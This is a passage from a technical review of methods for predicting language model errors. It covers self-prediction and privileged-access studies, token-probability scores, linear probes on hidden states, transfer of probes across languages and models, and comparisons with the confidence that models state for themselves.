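| Model making the prediction | Qwen2.5 7B's errors | Llama 3.1 8B's errors |
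|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.720 | 0.703 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.737 | 0.728 |

Llama predicted both its own errors and Qwen's better than Qwen did. The average score was 0.724 when the models predicted their own errors and 0.720 when they predicted each other's, a difference well within chance. Before any training, the models scored about 0.03 higher on average on their own errors, which could mean they have slight private information about them. Even then, Llama predicted Qwen's errors better than Qwen did, 0.656 against 0.565.

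When the predictor also sees the answer, its knowledge of the subject matters more. Qwen2.5 72B, which is more accurate than Llama 3 70B on this exam, was better than Llama at spotting Llama's errors. This is a practical reason to have a stronger model check a weaker model's answers.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models, including its own. They call the result a Generalized Correctness Model. Its input is the question, the full answer and the name of the model that wrote the answer. For all eight models, it predicted errors better than a predictor trained on that model's record alone, with an average AUROC of 0.866 against 0.825. For Qwen3-8B's own errors, training on all eight records instead of only its own raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.867. The general predictor also predicted Phi-3-mini's errors better than a predictor trained on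 Phi-3-mini's own record, with an AUROC of 0.876 against 0.853, even though its training data did not include that record.

The general predictor learned from eight times as many examples as each predictor it was compared with, so the comparison was uneven. It does show that much of what predicts one model's errors also predicts another's. There could still be a signal specific to each model's own errors, if it improves prediction less than the extra examples do.

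Xiao and colleagues also point out that a model's abilities can change in ways it couldn't have learned about in training. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B to save memory barely changed its accuracy, from 65.6% to 64.8%, but changed whether its answer was right on 20% of the questions. Anything the model had learned in training about which questions it could answer would be partly out of date. This argument doesn't apply to a model that judges each question from its current hidden states, because compression changes those too.

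### Predicting an answer and predicting an error

The strongest evidence for privileged access comes from a different task. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own output. A typical question gives the start of a sentence and asks for the second character of the model's continuation. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and compared the two on new kinds of prompts.

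| Model whose output is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its own answers had changed. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

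Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would write and then identifying the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models failed when the output was long, such as when they had to name the main character in a story they would write. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would involve privileged access, but point out that it requires no second-order computation.

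*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises two objections to *Looking Inward*. The first is that the models needed training before they showed the effect. The second is that Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o predicts it simply because GPT-4o is a very different model. Testing the pair in both directions doesn't rule this out, because any model resembles itself more than it resembles another.

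Song and colleagues tested 21 open models without extra training. In one experiment, they measured which of two nearly identical sentences a model assigned a higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a near-twin, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, and a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict.

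Both results can be right, because training may create an ability that models otherwise lack, and predicting the next few characters is a different task from judging grammar. A decisive experiment would repeat Binder and colleagues' comparison using a nearly identical model as the outside predictor.

Even if Binder and colleagues are right, a model that predicts its own answers better than other models do may not be better at predicting its own errors. It may correctly predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia without having any sign that this is wrong. Binder and colleagues note that correctness depends on a fact about the world that the model can't access directly. They suggest that self-simulation could still help if a model estimates the probability of each of its possible answers and uses those probabilities to judge its confidence. Their models also had no advantage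 in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

### Could the tests have missed a weak signal?

The main test in Moran and Whiting's *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* could easily miss a weak signal. Each model gave one yes or no per question, and a yes doesn't distinguish a likely success from a nearly certain one. Moran and Whiting had a fair reason to avoid numerical ratings, since models from different companies use such scales differently, but yes-or-no answers are a coarser measure.

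The questions add further noise. Moran and Whiting removed the Wikipedia passages that SQuAD's questions are about, and some questions may be ambiguous without them. They also removed the answer options from MMLU-Pro and had a language model rewrite the SciCode problems. They acknowledge that some questions may have become unanswerable. Shuffling the data protects against mistaking noise for a signal, but it can't recover a real signal hidden by noise.

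Other study designs do find some evidence that a model knows more about its own errors. In Ackerman's games, models' choices were weakly correlated with their own earlier results, even after adjusting for visible features of the questions, but Ackerman did not test whether another model could predict those results equally well. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, and each predicted a slightly higher chance of success on questions that it could answer and the other could not.

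Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, offer a reason why ordinary comparisons miss such a signal. They trained linear probes to predict a model's errors from its hidden states as it read each question, and compared these with probes that used another model's hidden states. On full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a second model's hidden states can predict the first model's errors fairly well just by indicating whether the second model would answer correctly.

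Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now gave better predictions than another model's in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The advantage was small, typically about 5% of the gap between the other model's score and a perfect score. In a version of the test that added a larger outside model, Gemma 2 9B's own hidden states raised the AUROC on trivia by 0.034 (from about 0.50 to about 0.53) when averaged over the layers tested, and by 0.081 at the best layer. On mathematics, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage.

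This difference between subjects makes sense if the private signal comes from memory. Whether a model has retained a fact depends on its own training, while the difficulty of a calculation depends mostly on the problem. But the main tests used models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes also read the models' hidden states directly, so the results are evidence that the models contain a little private information about their factual errors, but they may not use it when asked how confident they are.

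## How do methods that read a model's internals predict its errors?

Researchers can look for signs of a model's errors in its token probabilities, which some commercial providers supply, or in its hidden states.

### Token probabilities

Instead of multiplying an answer's token probabilities, researchers usually add their logarithms:

log P(answer | x) = Σ log p(t_i | x, earlier tokens)

Here x is the question and t_i is the answer's i-th token. Every extra token lowers the sum, as it does the product. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.6 has a log-probability of −0.51. A six-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a lower log-probability, −0.63, even though each of its tokens is more probable. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a common correction, *length normalization*, which divides the sum by the number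 of tokens. The six-token answer then scores −0.105, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 per token and is higher than the one-token answer's −0.51.

However, averaging can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with a probability of 0.6 for "Sydney" and 0.99 for each of the other five words. The average log-probability corresponds to 0.91 per word, so the answer looks safe. The lowest log-probability would reveal the uncertainty about "Sydney". *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) records both the average and the minimum.

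Entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't write. Researchers calculate it at each position by applying the formula used for semantic entropy to the probabilities of all possible next tokens, then average the results over the answer. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.6, its log-probability is the same however the model divides the remaining 0.4, but the entropy is higher if 40 other cities share that 0.4 equally than if two do.

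Both scores depend on wording as well as meaning. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives "computer" 0.30, "PC" 0.25 and "television" 0.35. If a multiple-choice question lists only "computer" and "television", the model appears to prefer "television", although it gives the other meaning a total of 0.55. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can't change the choice when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Here that probability is 0.35 and the gap is 0.05, so the condition isn't met. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing, and computes semantic entropy from these totals.

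Token probabilities can rank answers well without matching how often those answers are right. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested Qwen3 8B on Spanish factual questions. The length-normalized probability had an AUROC of 0.81 but an ECE of 0.61, because the model wrote fluent answers and only 18% of them were right. In smaller models the ranking can be poor too. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions. The average token probability was about 0.90 for right answers and 0.86 for the rest, with heavy overlap. Refusals could also score highly, since a model can assign high probability to the words "I don't know".

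### Building a linear probe

A linear probe is trained to find a direction in a model's hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built probes for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their procedure had five steps.

1. They put trivia questions to the model at temperature 0 and graded each answer as right or wrong.
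2. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything, at every second or fourth layer.
3. For each layer, they looked for a direction that separated the two groups.
4. They chose the layer with the best AUROC on held-out questions, from a set of 10,000 that they used only for this step. Early layers did poorly, and the best one usually lay between the middle and the end.
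5. They tested the probe on new topics, such as birth years and Olympic medals.

The usual form of a probe is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the predicted probability of a right answer. The product w·h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers and that a researcher had six graded questions:

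| Hidden state | Answer | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | Right | 6.5 | 0.998 |
| (2, 1) | Right | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| (1, 1) | Right | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| (1, 2) | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| (0, 0) | Wrong | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| (−1, 1) | Wrong | −4.5 | 0.01 |

The average hidden state is (2, 2) for the right answers and (0, 1) for the wrong ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use the difference between these averages as w, which is (2, 1). Setting b to −3.5 gives the point halfway between the averages a probability of 0.5. A new question with the hidden state (2, 2) scores 4 + 2 − 3.5 = 2.5, so p is 0.92. In the table, the right answer has the higher p in eight of the nine right-wrong pairs, an AUROC of 0.89. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use the scores only for ranking and don't convert them to probabilities. Many other researchers use logistic regression, which finds the w and b that make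 the recorded outcomes most probable.

A probe that fits its training data better doesn't always predict errors better. The weights (2, −1) would separate all six questions perfectly, but perhaps only by luck. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and when there are fewer questions than numbers, some set of weights almost always separates the questions perfectly, even if the labels are random. Kazei compresses each hidden state from 2,048 numbers to 16 before fitting. The probe must also be tested on questions that weren't used to train it. Kirin reports that earlier results were inflated because examples built from the same source item were in both the training and test data.

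### Reading the question or the answer

A probe that reads only the question gives every attempt at it the same score, as does a rating the model states before answering. A probe that also reads the answer can judge the attempt itself. Kyriakou and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on Qwen3 8B, using two sets of French questions. The AUROC was 0.73 and 0.71 on the two sets when the probe read the last token of the question, and 0.82 and 0.78 when it read the last token of the answer. Their probe learns a weighted average of all the model's layers instead of using a single layer.

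*LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and its probe reads the last token of each question-answer pair. Every question appears once with each label, so recognizing hard questions doesn't help the probe. But the model need not have written the correct answer, so such a probe tests whether the model can recognize a right answer more than whether it can detect its own mistakes.

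When a probe reads part of an answer, researchers can easily think it is predicting an error when it is only checking a conclusion the model has already stated. Kirin at first read solutions to logic puzzles up to the line that gives the final answer. In 56% of the solutions to one set of puzzles, the model had stated the correct conclusion before that line. Later tests used only the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not yet stated an answer.

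### Gnosis

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, argue that a single token's hidden state misses much of what happens during a long answer. Their method, Gnosis, reads the final layer's hidden states at every token of the question and answer, along with the model's attention patterns. Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head produces a grid of weights showing how much every token drew on each earlier token.

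Gnosis first shrinks the hidden states and the grids to a fixed size, so judging a long answer takes about as much computation as judging a short one. One small neural network then summarizes the hidden states, another summarizes the grids, and a third turns the two summaries into a probability that the answer is right. Together they add about 5 million parameters, and the language model stays unchanged. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate version for each model on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with two answers to each, and 40,000 trivia questions. The table gives the AUROC on new questions, including a multi-subject exam (MMLU-Pro) that was not in the training data.

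| Model | Competition mathematics | Trivia | Multi-subject exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The ECE was between 0.04 and 0.17. For Qwen3 1.7B, a small neural network that read only the final answer token reached 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69 on the three tests, so reading the whole answer helped considerably. Attention patterns added little on trivia but more on problems that need long reasoning. Gnosis was nearly as accurate after reading 40% of an answer as it was after reading all of it.

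The mathematics scores may overstate how well the method predicts errors. They pool contests of different difficulty, and none of the other methods in the main comparison uses only the question as input. Part of the 0.95 could therefore come from recognizing hard problems.

### Has the probe learned the question's difficulty?

A predictor that uses only the question's text, like the one Seo and colleagues built, can show how much of a probe's score may come from question difficulty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built theirs with an OpenAI text-embedding model and trained both it and their probe on trivia questions. The table gives the AUROC for each.

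| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B: probe | Llama 3.1 8B: text only | Llama 3.3 70B: probe | Llama 3.3 70B: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.826 | 0.759 |
| Birth years | 0.722 | 0.630 | 0.708 | 0.583 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.880 | 0.672 |
| Olympic medals | 0.680 | 0.623 | 0.770 | 0.568 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.858 | 0.528 | 0.835 | 0.449 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.534 | 0.558 | 0.499 | 0.573 |

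On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. A probe's AUROC of 0.80 on its training topic is therefore weak evidence that it detects anything specific to the model. The probe did better on most new topics, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the wording of trivia questions. That could still be general question difficulty, which hidden states may represent better than a text embedding does. A stricter comparison would use a probe on another language model's hidden states, as Ashuach and colleagues did.

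*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a weaker baseline. Its probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 in predicting whether a model's code would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Prompt length is only a crude measure of difficulty, so much of the gap could still reflect how hard the tasks look.

Kazei gives the text-based classifiers more information, including the topic and an expected difficulty category, and counts only what the probe adds to the best of them. For Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states added 2.4 percentage points of accuracy on the 784 questions, which was within the variation between test folds. For Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from two public question sets. Part of the difference between the models comes from the questions, but on those same two sets Llama's gains were still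 5.7 and 2.2 times Qwen's. Kazei notes that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to decline questions it tended to answer wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 describe nothing similar. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

Comparing attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant. On Kirin's logic puzzles, token probabilities and simple facts about the question predicted success with an AUROC of 0.681, and a probe on hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning did no better, at 0.683. But when one attempt at a puzzle succeeded and another failed, the probe scored the successful one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had learned something besides difficulty.

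This signal was also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens picked the successful attempt in 75% of the pairs. Wrong attempts tended to reach an answer sooner, and the probe did well mainly on pairs where that happened. To show that a probe detects something absent from the text, researchers therefore need a second baseline that uses everything the model has written so far.

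### Access, labels and cost

Using a probe requires access to the model's weights or a developer willing to run it. Developers do use probes against misuse of deployed commercial models, as Bakker and Louizos (2026) note in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*.

The second requirement is a set of graded answers that includes enough errors. This set can be small for a linear probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 questions, and 2,560 worked as well as all 48,540. Grading can be harder than fitting the probe. Kyriakou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 models as graders. The graders agreed with native speakers' labels on 90.3% of a sample but were less reliable in Japanese.

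Most of the computation goes into running the language model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about 160 hours of graphics-processor time for their six models, while fitting a probe took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. For gpt-oss-20B, Ghasemabadi and Niu generated the training data and trained Gnosis in about 12 hours on two processors, for about $25. A linear probe adds almost no computation when it is used, since the model computes its hidden states anyway. The larger burden is collecting answers and training a new probe, which is normally necessary for each model.

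### New tasks and languages

A probe can fail on a new task even when the hidden states contain a usable signal. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on questions about common misconceptions had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. On a fourth dataset they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they often ranked wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on that dataset, however, reached 0.99. Training on several datasets together raised the AUROC on datasets left out of training by 23 to 42 points in three instruction-tuned models.

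Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would judge its own answer correct, not whether the answer was correct. A probe trained on deciding whether one sentence implies another reached an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on the sentence task. Transfer seems more dependable among programming tasks. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that probes stayed well above chance on a second benchmark, though the best results still required training on that benchmark.

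Kyriakou and colleagues trained a probe on French and applied it unchanged to five other languages. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3 8B on factual questions, with the probe reading the last token of the answer.

| Language | Probe trained on French | Probe trained on the same language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 |
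| English | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 |

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that transfer broadly weakens with linguistic distance. Spanish and Japanese fit this pattern, but Russian did better than English, so distance doesn't explain everything. Calibration was less predictable. On exam questions, the ECE rose from 0.16 in French to 0.42 in Russian, while the AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. A company could use the French probe to rank Russian answers, but would need some graded Russian answers before trusting the probe's percentages.

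### New models and prompts

An ordinary probe works for only one model because the same position in two models' hidden states can represent different things. Suppose model B's hidden states are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, so that (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). The probe in the example above would then give this question a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.82. But the angles between different questions' hidden states would be the same in both models.

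Bakker and Louizos use these angles to move probes between models. In their question-answering tests, they run 300 fixed examples, called *anchors*, through every model. They then describe any new example by its angle to each anchor:

angle(h, a) = arccos( h·a / (|h| × |a|) )

Here a is the anchor's hidden state, and |h| and |a| are the lengths of the two vectors. Every model therefore produces a list of 300 numbers in the same order, whatever the size of its hidden states. A probe trained on one model's list can be used on another's without any graded answers from the second model. To avoid matching layers between models, Bakker and Louizos join the hidden states from all layers before computing the angles.

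They tested this on mathematics problems, predicting from the first 128 tokens whether a solution would be right. Ordinary probes trained on the new model itself had an average AUROC of 0.779. Angle-based probes borrowed from other models reached 0.780 without using graded answers from the new model. Borrowing failed for gpt-oss-20B, where the AUROC was 0.524, compared with about 0.785 for a probe trained on that model. A user would have needed graded answers from the new model to notice the failure.

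Error predictors may transfer more easily between models from the same family. Ghasemabadi and Niu used a version of Gnosis trained on Qwen3 1.7B to judge mathematics answers from Qwen3 4B Thinking. Its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the version trained on the 4B model itself. Transfer worked best between models that write in a similar style, such as two reasoning models.

Changing the prompt can weaken a probe even on the same model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on multiple-choice questions and then removed the opening instruction, leaving only the question, the options and "Answer:". The AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 11.1 points on average, from about 0.93 to 0.82. Angle-based probes fell by 8.1 points on the model they were trained on, but those trained on other models changed by only about 1 point, moving from about 4 points behind to ahead. Bakker and Louizos suggest,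 tentatively, that the best probes for a single model rely partly on features that don't carry over to another model or prompt. These probes predicted which option was correct, not whether the model would choose it, so the fall is only indirect evidence about error prediction.

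## Do internal signals predict errors better than asking the model?

Some predictors that read hidden states reach an AUROC of 0.95 or more, while the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.50 to 0.81 across the 33 models in Cacioli's exam test. These figures can't be compared directly because they come from different models and questions. Only studies that apply both methods to the same answers can settle which is better, and even these can unfairly favour one method.

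### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison meets four conditions.

1. *The same answers.* Both methods judge the same answers from the same model, with the same grades and at the same point. A probe that reads a finished solution has an advantage over a rating the model gave before it started.

2. *The same labelled data.* A researcher needs graded answers to train a probe. The same answers can be used to correct the model's stated confidence.

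3. *New topics.* A probe may learn something that holds only for the topic it was trained on, so a test on that topic alone favours the probe.

4. *A text-only baseline.* A classifier that reads only the text shows how much of a score comes from recognizing hard questions.

Researchers often meet the second condition with *isotonic regression*. It replaces each stated value with a measured accuracy, and the corrected values never decrease as the stated values increase. Suppose a model states 70%, 80% and 90% on 100 answers each, and gets 40, 30 and 65 right. The answers at 80% were less accurate than those at 70%, so the method merges these two groups and assigns both their joint accuracy, 35%. The answers at 90% get 65%. On these 300 answers, the ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.

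Like other relabelling, correcting stated confidence against graded answers can close a gap in calibration but not in discrimination. If a study finds that a probe has a lower ECE than uncorrected stated confidence, correcting the stated confidence with a few hundred graded answers might have lowered its ECE as much.

### Better calibration

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. The model reads a question and several news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability. The researchers trained a probe on the model's hidden states across the prompt and the reasoning. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below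 50% but overconfident above it. Forecasts with a stated probability of 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% only 44%.

The probe was no better at picking out the wrong forecasts, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758 for the stated probabilities. This comparison used uncorrected probabilities, and replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% would probably have removed much of the difference in ECE. The probe was still better calibrated on two sets of questions from other sources, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 on sports and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera news.

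Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, use a probe to change the confidence a model states. The probe predicts from the question how often the model will solve it. They correct this prediction with isotonic regression, then add a vector to the model's hidden states while it writes its confidence. The vector is the average difference between the model's hidden states when it states high and low confidence about the same question. Miao and Ungar set the vector's strength for each question to make the stated confidence match the probe's prediction.

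On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. The model's written confidence is then essentially a copy of the probe's estimate, so the result supports using the probe rather than asking the model. The comparison is also uneven because graded answers were used to correct the probe's estimates but not the original stated confidences. A low ECE is possible without information about individual questions, but the probe did capture some, since a probe of this kind explained up to 55% of the variation in Qwen's success rates on new questions. Without a text-only baseline, it is unclear how much of this reflected the general difficulty of the questions.

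Yang and colleagues did recalibrate the stated confidences. They tested three models on seven datasets, from trivia to contest mathematics, and compared each prediction with the model's success rate over 100 attempts. The model stated its confidence before answering, and the probe read only the question. In their version of P(True), they asked the model before it answered whether it could answer correctly, and used the probability of "Yes". The table shows their published Brier scores, averaged over the seven datasets.

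| Model | Stated | Stated, recalibrated | P(True), recalibrated | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.184 | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.238 | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.078 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.073 |

Recalibration removed almost four fifths of the gap between stated confidence and the probe for Olmo, and almost nine tenths for Qwen. Some of this improvement didn't require distinguishing one question from another. On a set of obscure facts that Qwen rarely got right, recalibration cut its Brier score from 0.467 to 0.027, largely by lowering confidence that had been far too high across the whole set.

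The probe still beat recalibrated stated confidence on all seven datasets for Olmo and on five for Qwen. Across all three models, it beat raw stated confidence in 16 of 21 comparisons and recalibrated stated confidence in 12, with one tie. This is fairly good evidence that probes have a modest advantage in some models. However, the training and test questions were of the same kind, and the comparison didn't include a classifier that reads only the question's text.

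### Better discrimination

Sarfati and colleagues also found that probes discriminated better than stated probabilities in two models with no special training in forecasting. The AUROC was 0.768 for the probe and 0.669 for the stated probabilities in GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.783 and 0.691 respectively in GLM-4.5-Air. The probes read the model's reasoning up to the final answer, but that reasoning sometimes already contained a drafted answer or a probability. Without such cases, the probe's advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, which could be due to chance.

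The probes may have detected whether the articles in the prompt contained the correct answer, which a careful reader could also see. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe on the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Much of the information was therefore about the question and the articles, and a classifier given the same text might have picked up part of it.

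The same researchers trained probes on about 4,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 580 solutions to problems from harder contests. The probe read the hidden state just before the final answer. For the original Qwen3-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token probabilities. For a version of Qwen trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe reached 0.929, compared with 0.865 for token probabilities, again the best competing signal. But recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. In this test, the probe was therefore the better choice for finding errors but not for giving accurate percentages. The test pools contests of different difficulty, which probably raises all these AUROCs.

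Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found the largest gap in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B's written solutions to 100 mathematics problems and compared it with other methods on 200 new problems.

| Method | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the solution | 0.953 | One pass through the model |
| Agreement among five solutions | 0.823 | Five solutions |
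| P(True) | 0.721 | One query |
| Probability of the solution's tokens | 0.676 | None |
| Stated confidence from 1 to 5 | 0.674 | One query |

The average stated confidence was 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

The figure of 0.953 probably overstates how well the probe detects errors in a particular solution. Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems, and 18 problems had both right and wrong solutions. For those 18, the probe's average error score was 0.481 for wrong solutions and 0.278 for right ones. The reported standardized difference of 0.55 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores followed bell curves with equal spread. Much of the 0.953 may therefore reflect which problems are hard for the model. When the researchers used the probe to choose the best of 12 solutions, 62% of the choices were right, compared with 56% for a random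 choice and 75% for the most common answer.

The text-only baseline covers only the first step of each solution, where it reached 0.590 and the probe reached 0.787. This is evidence that the hidden states contained something a simple word-based classifier missed. But the probe's 0.953 is for complete solutions, where signs of an error in the text are easier to find, and no text baseline was reported for those. The result also varies between models. On new problems, the probe's AUROC was only 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.811 for Llama 3.1 8B.

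### Where asking does as well or better

Yang and colleagues' results for gpt-oss-20B were the opposite of those for Olmo and Qwen. Recalibrated stated confidence beat the probe on six datasets and tied on the seventh, and even raw stated confidence beat it on five. This is probably because gpt-oss-20B is a reasoning model and can work on a problem before rating its chances, while the probe is based only on the question. But getting the stated confidence required generating a whole reply, while the probe took less computation than generating a single token, so a user who wants to use little computation to decide which questions to attempt might still choose the probe.

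Token probabilities are especially hard to interpret in translation, where several synonyms may be equally good and split the probability between them. Asking the model avoids this problem. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) compared two internal signals, token probability and entropy, with five ways of asking a model which parts of a translation are doubtful. Aya23 and Llama 3 70B had translated the texts from English into five languages, and people had marked the errors.

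Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, and *recall*, the share of wrong tokens that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

None of the methods in the study was good at finding translation errors. The best average F1 was 0.17. A method would get that score if a translation had 75 wrong tokens and it flagged 100 tokens, of which 15 were actually wrong, giving a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 0.20.

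Stated methods did better than both internal signals in five of the ten combinations of model and language, and the internal signals never significantly beat every stated method. This comparison slightly favors asking because it sets the best of five stated methods against the best of two internal signals. Having the model grade each word from "very uncertain" to "very certain" worked best on average for Llama, with an F1 of 0.17 against 0.13 for entropy. For Aya23, the same method did worse than everything except random guessing. AUROC results also varied by model, as entropy scored higher for Aya23 and numerical ratings scored higher for Llama.

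Entropy was the best-calibrated method, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 for Aya23 and 0.05 for Llama, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for the best method that used the model's stated confidence. But judging by the random baseline's F1, only about 4% of Aya23's tokens and 6% of Llama's were wrong, so assigning every token 95% confidence would also have given an ECE near 0.

Marashian and colleagues did not tell the models that the translations were their own, so the ratings measure how well a model judges a translation more than how well it monitors itself. Stated and internal scores were nearly unrelated, with rank correlations of at most 0.19, so each kind of signal may detect errors that the other misses. The study didn't test probes, so it doesn't show how asking compares with reading hidden states.

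### A gain over a weak baseline

The apparent size of the gain also depends on which reading of the output it is compared with. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported that hidden states contain more information about correctness than models' outputs use. For each of 50 questions with known answers, they computed the difference between the hidden state for the right answer and the average hidden state for the wrong ones. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then scored each option of a new question by how far its hidden state lay along that direction.

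Choosing the option with the highest score raised accuracy on science questions by up to 32 percentage points, from 48% to 80% for Qwen2.5 7B. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy rose by 38 to 52 points.

The baseline for these gains chose the option whose text had the highest average log-probability. That score depends on wording as well as meaning, so a low score for the right option doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. Having the model choose a lettered option, as in an ordinary multiple-choice test, would avoid this problem. The gains are therefore weak evidence that hidden states contain more information than the output does.

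The larger gains on TruthfulQA may reflect more than wording, because a model may repeat a popular misconception even though its hidden states distinguish that misconception from the truth. A simpler possibility is that a direction fitted to 50 of the dataset's questions learns the style of its right answers, which often deny something or are cautiously worded.

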